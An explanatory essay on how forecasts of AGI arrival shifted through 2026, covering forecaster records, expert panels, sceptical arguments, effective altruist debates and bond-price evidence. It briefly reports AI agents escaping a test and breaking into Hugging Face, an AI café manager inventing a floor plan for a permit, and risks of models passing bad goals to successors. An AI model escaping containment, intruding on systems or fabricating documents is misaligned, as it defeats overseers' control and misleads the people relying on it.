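The AI Futures Project became well known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The following winter, its members moved their forecasts later, and newspapers reported that they had pushed back their predicted date for the end of the world. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that such articles compared two different things. In April 2025 the group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but its median forecast, the date by which it thought the chance reached 50%, was later. Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had said so at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he suggested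 reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

Even so, the medians changed a lot. This table gives the year by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland each thought there was a 50% chance of AGI, defined as TED-AI. The group reconstructed some of the older entries from remarks about similar milestones.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
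| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By November 2026, Lifland's median for an SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027 in a single step.

Some of these changes came from new data and some from personal judgement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April 2026 change partly to METR's revised measurements and to new models that continued the faster trend. But Kokotajlo also cut, from three years to one, the time horizon he thought AI needed to replace programmers, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months, so that decision alone brought the date forward by about six months.

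Good forecasters change their minds when the evidence changes, but it is worrying if a new forecast falls outside what they previously considered likely. Lifland passes that test fairly easily, though his August range was so wide that few outcomes would have failed it. He gave an 80% chance that AI would become able to replace programmers between June 2027 and October 2070. The model did worse, given the 4%. The group also said in August that agreement among three methods made it somewhat more confident in its dates, but it abandoned those dates within three months. This is a reason to be cautious about how well the methods agreed in November.

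Kokotajlo's longer record is better. His medians since late 2020 have all fallen between 2027 and the end of 2030, so he hasn't kept AGI a fixed number of years away. The group also estimated in August that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace of *AI 2027*, though it was judging its own forecast. The swings are a good reason to doubt that the group can tell 2027 from 2030, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI in 2050.

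### Forecasting crowds and expert panels

Pooling many people's forecasts works well when their errors are independent and cancel out. It works less well if the forecasters all read the same blog posts, and few of them have a track record on long-range questions.

Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, predict when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Before METR's report on Anthropic came out, about 1,900 forecasters gave a median of November 2030, with the middle half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036. The criteria are stricter than most people would guess. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains that the system must survive questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine, show expertise in many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble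 a model car. A version of the question with easier tests and no robotics requirement had a median of September 2027.

In 2023 the median for the harder question was October 2031, after falling by about 25 years in a single year. In February 2026 it was April 2033, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. By the autumn of 2026, the crowd's date had moved by only about a year since 2023 despite the progress in AI, perhaps because the question also requires a robot.

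The site's forecasts also don't fit together very well. A separate group of 357 forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after the weaker form of AGI. That would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the other forecasters expected the first fully general system. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, but the mismatch suggests that the forecasters aren't all imagining the same future.

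In November 2026, Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its forecast date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, alongside "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do two things:

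1. Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
2. Do so for no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

The institute asked when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The panel's median answer was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both answers assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the panel's median would be later, probably in the late 2050s. The experts gave a 25% chance of agreement before the end of 2039 with the assumption, or about 20% without it.

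The gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's reflects a real disagreement, mostly about whether AI research is about to speed itself up. Differences in wording can't explain it. TED-AI has to beat top experts, a higher standard than the 90th percentile, yet the AI Futures Project gives it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The panel's cost limit and the need for its members to agree might add a few years, but not twenty.

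The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra, the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, and its record of forecasting fast-moving abilities is poor. Its median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030. In May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If that figure has since doubled every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey. The median expert in that survey gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and this happened within about a year.

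Superforecasters have done no better on this kind of question. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had given a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). These misses all concern mathematics or programming, where answers are easiest to check. They show that the panels have underestimated the pace of AI progress in those subjects, but not necessarily in the office jobs that their AGI question is mostly about.

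The same experts gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. They gave AGI about a 20% chance by roughly the same date, so some of them must expect AI to transform society before it can do every office job.

### Surveys of researchers, and what wording can do

The largest survey of AI researchers is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the forecast reached 50% in 2116.

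An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps "task" makes people think of benchmarks and "occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. Whatever the reason, the respondents can't have had a settled view, and a headline that quotes only one of these dates is misleading. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey.

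People who build AI are not necessarily experts in predicting its progress. Also, only a minority of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and those willing to answer a long survey about the future may differ from the rest.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method, not a date, though people often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far away. A researcher who expects one more breakthrough in 2028 could have agreed with the majority. It is also unclear whether the reasoning models and agents of 2026 count as the "current approaches" of 2025.

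### The case for decades

Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have made the best-known technical arguments that today's methods won't reach AGI. Marcus, who dismissed *AI 2027* as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that the industry's optimism rests on "scaling laws", the finding that models predict text better as they get bigger. He said these are only observed regularities and may not last, just as Moore's law for computer chips slowed down. Better text prediction also needn't bring reliability or understanding, in his view. Marcus thinks AI also needs symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and representations as ordinary software does.

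Marcus was right that the trend didn't have to continue, but progress hasn't stalled. Models have improved enormously since 2022, and they improved faster in the past year than in the years before. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting models use symbolic tools, such as code and proof checkers. That partly supports Marcus's view of what AI was missing, but companies added some of the missing parts quickly, which undermines the conclusion that AGI must be far away. Unreliability is still a problem, as Epoch found when it tested Astra on its staff's own work.

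LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models lack a necessary ingredient, a good internal model of the physical world that they could use to predict the results of actions and plan. He attributes this to their learning mostly from text. He has also argued mathematically that errors compound. If a model has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each word, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on track is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer stays on track 37% of the time and a 10,000-word answer almost never does.

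The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one. Today's reasoning models often correct their mistakes, which is why they can finish programming tasks that run to far more than 10,000 words. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better. Pictures caused most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam*, the Google researchers' test of easy questions, and robots are still well behind chatbots. But LeCun's own forecast is shorter than "decades". In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and he has since founded a company to build the kind of system he thinks is needed, so he has a financial interest too.

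The most precise argument for a long wait is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest whose judges put the chance at between about 10% and 45%. The paper lists ten things that would all have to happen by 2043 and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% |
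| Make AI learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% |
| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% |
| Avoid a delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| Avoid derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
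| All ten | 0.4% |

A long list of required steps has a low joint probability even when each step is likely. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a joint chance of 35%, and at 80% each the joint chance is 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think their framework is fair because each estimate is conditional and the steps are generic enough to cover many routes.

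Whether they are right depends on how much the steps share causes. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 58% chance of success, which is about the average here. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.4%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that AI becomes very good at research, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and that otherwise each has a 44% chance. Each step still has a 58% chance overall, but the chance that all ten succeed is now above 10%, about 25 times as high, because the success of one step is evidence that the others will succeed too.

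Conditional estimates take care of this in principle, but it is hard to imagine a world in which the first four steps have already happened and then estimate the fifth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did make some adjustments, assuming much faster construction of chip factories in a world on the way to AGI, but also more risk of war and regulation. They doubted that AI would rapidly accelerate progress in computer hardware.

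Three years later, their software estimates look low. Astra learns new games in fewer moves than people, though it still can't remember them afterwards, and AI now does a substantial part of AI research. Even if the first two steps were certain, the total would rise only to 1.7%. The 16% estimate for running costs matters more, and it also looks doubtful, because AI already costs less than a person on many of the tasks it can do. If the first three steps were all certain, the remaining seven would give 10%, the bottom of the judges' range.

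That 10% mostly reflects robots, chip factories and politics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were forecasting AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and they expected "stunning advancements" well before then. Their estimate is therefore compatible with an SAR in 2027, unless AI that good at research would also soon solve robotics and chip production. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, posted by a sceptic in 2025, made the riskier prediction that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's results already make that look doubtful, but METR measured progress in software, so nobody yet knows whether AI can do the same for factories and robots.

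## What effective altruists conclude, and the objections to them

Effective altruists disagree about these dates almost as much as everyone else, and many of them don't work on AI. Their three main causes are global poverty, factory farming and global catastrophic risk, which includes the risk from AI, according to The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026). The movement has no leader or spokesperson, as Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) points out, so nobody can state its official position on AGI.

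Those who do work on AI mostly expect it to automate AI research within a few years. They think most of that change is still to come, and they care more about it than about the arrival of AGI. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped start the movement, explains why in *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026). He thinks it is already debatable whether today's systems are AGI, though he would set the bar a bit higher than Chen and colleagues did in *Nature*. But he plans around a later point, when AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, or has put half of all people permanently out of work, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. Work that produces results after that point will probably be disrupted, so that point is the deadline, and Brockman's announcement doesn't change when it falls.

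A commenter objected that people could argue for years about whether AI can take over, just as they argue about AGI. Ord agreed but said he knew of no precise milestone that would serve the same purpose. If the milestone were AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, for example, forecasters would struggle with the last few jobs, some of which might stay with humans for legal reasons.

Ord's dates are much later than those of the AI Futures Project. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range from about three years to more than a century. He also doubts that recursive self-improvement will set off an intelligence explosion, but he considers self-improvement one of the biggest issues in AI because even a temporary speed-up could be dangerous. If five years of progress happened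 in one, the smaller accidents that usually lead to regulation might not happen. A model with bad goals could also pass them on to the successor it helps design.

### A modest chance of something very large

Effective altruists can argue for preparing now even if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Ord compares governments to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but that doesn't justify the mayor in assuming it won't.

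A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI within five years, and a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone. Suppose also that a $1 billion research programme would cut the 5% to 4%. The programme would lower the overall chance of extinction by 10% of 1 percentage point, or one in a thousand. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million expected lives saved, at $125 each. Charities that hand out malaria nets save a life for very roughly $5,000, so the programme looks 40 times better. It would still look four times better if the chance of transformative AI were only 1%, so somebody who thinks AGI is unlikely by 2030 could accept the argument.

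This calculation includes only people alive today, so it avoids the common objection that such arguments depend on counting trillions of future people. Some effective altruists do count them.

The one-percentage-point reduction in risk is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys. The true figure could be a thousandth of that, or negative. Critics on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, have pointed out that some proposals made in the name of safety, such as racing China or sabotaging rival projects, might make a catastrophe more likely. If the programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 40% chance of raising it by one, the expected benefit falls by four fifths, to 0.2 points. At 50–50 odds, it is zero.

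The critics also say that spending on preparation should be compared with the best other use of the money, which might be preventing nuclear war. And if transformative AI will probably arrive in the 2050s, some of the spending might do more good later, when people know what the systems look like. Preparing may still be worthwhile despite these objections, but "10% is enough" isn't an argument by itself, because the case also needs evidence that a particular project helps.

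Even people who accept the argument disagree about which projects to choose. Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. If it would otherwise do three times as much good as a quick project, it still does 2.4 times as much. He worries that effective altruists neglect slow work such as building organisations and founding research fields. A commenter on Ord's essay puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years at 50%, which would reduce the book's advantage to 1.5 times. The commenter also argues that near-term work has more leverage, since fewer people are doing it and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. That leverage could make the quick project the better choice, depending on the project.

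### Wiblin's review of the evidence from 2026

Rob Wiblin hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that Benjamin Todd co-founded. In January 2026 he explained why forecasters had been moving their predicted dates for AGI later, just as they began to move them earlier again. He says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. He tried again on 3 July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), which presents seven pieces of evidence.

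| Evidence | What Wiblin reports | Effect on his timeline |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | Anthropic's was growing fast enough to multiply 85-fold in a year | Sooner |
| METR's time horizons | Doubling every four months | None, as he expected |
| Anthropic's Mythos model | Six months of progress in three, then the old pace | Slightly sooner |
| AI's part in AI research | Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Sooner |
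| AI running a business | A café and a shop both lost money | Later |
| Mathematics | AI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear |
| The cost of long reasoning | About 3% of the cost of hiring a person | Sooner |

He also counts the arrival of useful coding agents, about a year before he expected them, as a reason for earlier dates.

Wiblin took back an earlier argument because of the 3% figure. In January he had said that more than half of 2025's gains probably came from letting models think longer about each question, so AI might cost more than the people it replaced. Redwood Research then found that AI's cost on METR's tasks, as a share of what a person would cost, hadn't risen. Models were thinking longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which also take people longer. Wiblin warns that this is one analysis of one benchmark, but if it is right, companies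 could give a model about 30 times as long to think before it cost as much as a person.

Some of Anthropic's evidence was weaker than it first seemed. Mythos suggested a better research direction than a human had chosen in 64% of cases, but the staff had picked cases in which they thought the human had gone wrong. When they thought the human had chosen well, Mythos had a better idea only 20% of the time. Another weakness is that AI models judged which direction was better.

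Wiblin is cautious mainly because of how AI performs when it runs a business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put one AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm and another in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The café's manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and the shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so the losses alone are weak evidence. The comparison with people is cleaner in a simulated vending-machine business, where the models made around $10,000 and the designers think a good human player would make over $60,000.

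Wiblin concluded that his timeline had shortened by about a year. He would be shocked if AI fully automated AI research in 2026, but he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. In his view, four questions separate people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

1. How many skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people? Good coding isn't enough, but very fast and numerous AI researchers might not have to match the best humans at everything.
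2. Do today's models lack something essential that current training can't easily provide, such as original insight or the ability to learn from few examples?
3. Does training on tasks with checkable answers also make models better at tasks without them?
4. If AI did all the research, how much faster would it go? A shortage of computer chips might limit the gain to a doubling, or the gain might be twentyfold.

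Parts of Wiblin's review soon became outdated. He was a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, but within five months it had settled two Millennium Prize Problems. He had already decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch messier work instead, so by his own reasoning the proofs needn't change his dates much. His reading of the Mythos evidence is a bigger problem. He took the return to the old pace as a sign that the jump came from training an unusually large model, though he said two data points couldn't settle it. METR's November study found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI was the main cause. That bears on his fourth question, because progress has apparently doubled in speed before AI does all of the research.

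His third question is still open. METR's newest tests suggest that models are still much weaker at tasks that require judgement, but nobody has a good way to tell whether the gap is closing.

### MacAskill's proposal for the movement

If AGI may be near, the movement also has to decide what to do about its older causes. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who launched the charitable-giving organisation Giving What We Can with Ord in 2009, addressed this in his October 2025 essay "Effective altruism in the age of AGI". He proposed that the movement help society through the whole transition to a world with AGI, not just help keep AI under control.

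MacAskill gave examples in a February interview with Wiblin (2026). One is AI "character", meaning how models behave when they advise a head of state or when somebody asks them to help seize power. Very few people inside the companies make these decisions, which may shape most of the world's workforce. Another is whether AI systems deserve rights or welfare protections, which he expects to become a mainstream issue within five years. He also wants more work on preventing coups and on aligning systems much smarter than people. He thinks effective altruists suit this work because they care about the scale of a problem, try to find out what is true before taking a side, and don't mind ideas that sound strange.

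Members had worried about the movement's direction before MacAskill's essay appeared. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a 2025 forum post, describes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the post, they behave as if they no longer need the movement's ideas after using them to find the right problem, and it calls this a dangerous path.

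MacAskill would answer that those ideas are still needed, because nobody knows what will make AGI go well and people will have to keep changing course. Others in the movement reply that research agendas are now taking shape, so there is less need for people who are good at choosing between causes.

His proposal does little for members who fear that AI is crowding out work on poverty and animal welfare, since it mostly adds more AI causes. The movement is at least growing. Donations through it rose by 40% to 50% in a year, to about $1.8 billion, according to figures in the interview, though that total doesn't show how the money was divided between causes. The case for his proposal also depends far more on AGI forecasts than the case for malaria nets does, because most of the work on AI rights can wait if AGI is 40 years away.

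### Dissent inside the movement

Some members think the movement has got AI wrong. In late 2025 a critic on the EA Forum argued that there was very probably an AI bubble, and hoped its collapse would make effective altruists re-examine their beliefs, as the fall of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had in 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors and was later convicted of fraud. The critic predicted that people might respond badly to a crash, either by reinterpreting their forecasts to seem right or by repeatedly postponing the predicted date by a few years.

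That is good advice for forecasters, and it would be better if they also wrote down in advance what would change their minds. The critic's evidence has held up poorly. It included the claim that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for businesses, but by May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion, and Wiblin estimates that it was selling answers for more than twice what they cost to produce. A crash could still happen, but it would be stronger evidence that investors had overpaid than that the models lack useful abilities.

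The same critic complained that effective altruists were ignoring Ord's work on how much computation scaling requires. In 2025 Ord estimated that if companies relied on reinforcement learning alone, another improvement as large as the jump between GPT generations would take about a million times the total training computation. He estimated that xAI, which had trained its Grok 4 model on 200,000 chips, would have had to replace each chip with five new data centres as large as the original and run them on five years' worth of the world's electricity.

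The estimate suggests that this one method will run out, but companies also trained much larger models and made their methods more efficient, and progress sped up in the following year. Ord made a more cautious version of the argument in his 80,000 Hours interview. He said that computing power for AI grew quickly partly because companies spent more each year and took chips away from other uses, and that neither can continue forever. Wiblin agrees that growth will probably slow around 2030 for this reason. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer.

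A third dispute concerns "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", a 2025 paper by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They calculated that AI's total capacity for thinking was growing about 25-fold a year and the number of human researchers about 4% a year, so AI's capacity was growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's research effort. They argued that research will speed up enormously once AI's contribution rivals the human one.

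A cognitive scientist on the forum replied that this comparison is unfair because it counts faster chips and better software as extra AI researchers but doesn't count the better tools that human researchers get each year. The scientist also thought the paper relied too much on benchmarks, and knew of no case in which a language model had greatly accelerated scientific research. That last point was reasonable in the spring of 2025 but is no longer true.

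One of the paper's authors conceded that benchmark results don't always carry over to real work, and that speeding up only part of a job has limited value. If AI did a fifth of a researcher's work 1,000 times faster, the researcher would finish only about 25% more. The author put the chance of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone at perhaps 40%, and thought AI was unlikely to beat people at practically every mental skill by 2030. The paper's critics and its authors were therefore closer on dates than the title suggests.

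### Who holds Anthropic shares

Outsiders often question effective altruists' motives. Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. His argument applies mainly to Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the movement.

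Among people linked to the movement, Anthropic's seven co-founders have the largest known holdings. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and all seven have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, those promises would be worth nearly $100 billion if the stakes haven't shrunk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, says he isn't part of the movement, but he has signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least 10% of his income. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and now works at Anthropic. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, explained in a 2019 blog post why he identified as an effective altruist.

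Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, the movement's biggest grantmaker. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the couple donated a stake of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says they didn't go to Coefficient itself.

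Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety work, and Bankman-Fried were early investors too, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum. FTX's bankruptcy administrators have since sold Bankman-Fried's stake. Many ordinary employees also own shares, and some have signed the 10% pledge, but nobody has published how many.

Moskovitz's reply addresses only personal profit. A conflict of interest remains, because his foundation will have billions more to give away if Anthropic does well. Any charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff has a similar conflict. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, claims that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and has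 refused to fund her group for that reason. Transformer, which reported all this, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

This conflict would most naturally make people reluctant to stop Anthropic, which is Connor Williams's complaint. It less clearly explains why effective altruists think advanced AI is near, since Coefficient, under its earlier name, funded AI safety work before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. The money also hasn't silenced everyone. Wiblin, who declined in 2023 to sign a well-known open letter calling for a pause, ended his July review by saying that the benefits of slowing AI down would soon outweigh the drawbacks. The ties are a good reason to want safety reviewers whose donors hold no shares in the companies they review.

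### The charge of coordinated publicity

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). His post reached more than a hundred million people within a day. Ben Goertzel, the AGI researcher who had thought Astra lacked a creative spark, at first took the story at face value.

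A week later he had changed his mind. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, describes Coxon as a committed effective altruist who joined the industry to change it and timed his departure deliberately. In 2021, before working on large models, Coxon had a fellowship at a London college for political technology that had reportedly taken effective altruist grants. In 2022 he reportedly received a scholarship of $20,159 from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, though Goertzel admits that the exact figure is now "online gossip". For years 80,000 Hours had encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from within.

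If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because it doesn't show that a neutral engineer became frightened by what he saw. But Coxon still believed the danger was real after about three years of training models at OpenAI, and he left Anthropic two months before his shares vested. Goertzel accepts that Coxon seems sincere.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, goes further. He says effective altruism has caused an unfounded panic and that its followers want to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans, The Free Press Journal reports. Palantir sells AI software, so Sankar, too, has an interest in the outcome. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes the most detailed version of the charge. It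 traces links between the movement and two nonprofits that helped organise the July open letter on pacing AI development, which about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed.

Some of those links are real, such as shared funders, but others are little more than an account on the EA Forum or a speech at a conference. Open letters always need organisers, and campaigners on every side of politics time their announcements. The newspaper's account shows that people who shared a belief worked together to promote it, but not that they invented the events they responded to. In July, for instance, OpenAI itself disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the software platform Hugging Face.

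Zvi Mowshowitz replies differently in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He points out that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and that the most worried employees keep resigning so that they can speak about it. This is a good answer to people who think the warnings are marketing for the companies, but not to Goertzel or Sankar, who accuse a network of activists and donors. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in the Khaleej Times that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them and that the movement could explain them better.

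### Right about the direction, wrong about the speed

Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes the movement's beliefs more seriously than its motives. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" that many effective altruists and AI researchers share. They believe AI will soon automate most AI research, which will quickly produce systems far better than any human at almost every mental task. They expect those systems to transform the world soon after they arrive, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade.

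Each of these claims is about both the direction and the speed of change. Williams accepts the direction, but he expects self-improvement to be slower, superintelligence to be weaker and more uneven, and its effects to be more gradual. One of his reasons is that it would take extraordinary evidence to show that the largest and fastest transformation in history will happen in the next few years.

That is a sensible starting point, but it should give way as evidence comes in, and Williams admits there is already a good deal of it. He thinks the believers have forecast AI's abilities better than many of their critics have. He also says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the believers may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in society's decisions.

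This brings him close to Ord, who also doubts there will be an explosion but wants governments to prepare for one. The disagreement about speed still matters, though. If Williams is right, governments will see weaker systems cause smaller accidents and can write rules in response, as they did with cars. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments would have to write most of those rules before the accidents happen.

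## Evidence from bond and share prices

Some economists think market prices are a better guide to when AGI will arrive than forecasts on websites such as Metaculus, because investors risk money while forecasters risk only their reputations. The best-known version of this argument uses real interest rates, and Halperin bases his skepticism on it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted it on the EA Forum in January 2023 and later turned it into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023).

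### Why people who expect a boom save less

Halperin's rule of thumb covers only the case in which AI makes people richer. But people who expect everyone to be dead in ten years have even less reason to save, so transformative AI should raise real interest rates whether it turns out well or badly. This makes interest rates more useful evidence than share prices, because the threat of extinction would lower share prices, while a boom could raise or lower them.

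The argument rests on a standard formula in economics. With the risk of extinction written separately, it is:

r ≈ ρ + γg + p

- *r* is the real interest rate.
- *ρ* is impatience, or how much people prefer having something now to having it a year later.
- *γ* is aversion to uneven consumption, or how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If *γ* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to somebody who consumes twice as much.
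- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption.
- *p* is the yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. If everyone is sure the economy will grow by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If they are sure of 30% growth, a common benchmark for the growth AI might bring, the rate is 31%.

Chow and colleagues tested the growth part of the formula using data on inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates tended to come before a decade of faster growth. The result is encouraging, but the data go back only a few decades and the ten-year periods overlap, so there are few independent cases.

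The evidence on extinction is indirect, because nobody has measured how that risk has changed over time. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but they concern people's responses to their own risk of death rather than to the risk of human extinction.

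### How much a given chance of AI should move the rate

Real investors are uncertain, and that changes the result a lot. Suppose growth stays at 2% for ten years, then jumps to 30% if transformative AI arrives and remains at 2% if it doesn't. Impatience and *γ* are as before, and there is still no risk of extinction.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives in year ten | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
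| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | About 3.35% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

At even odds, the interest rate is far below the midpoint between 3% and 21.7% because the bond's payment matters much more in a world without the boom. After 20 years of 30% growth, people would be about 270 times richer than they would otherwise have been, so the payment would be worth almost nothing to them. People therefore buy the bond almost entirely for the case in which AI doesn't arrive. A 10% chance of arrival lowers the bond's value by about 10%, which over 30 years adds only a third of a percentage point to the annual rate. A 10% chance of extinction over the same period would have almost the same effect, because the payment would be worth nothing if everyone died.

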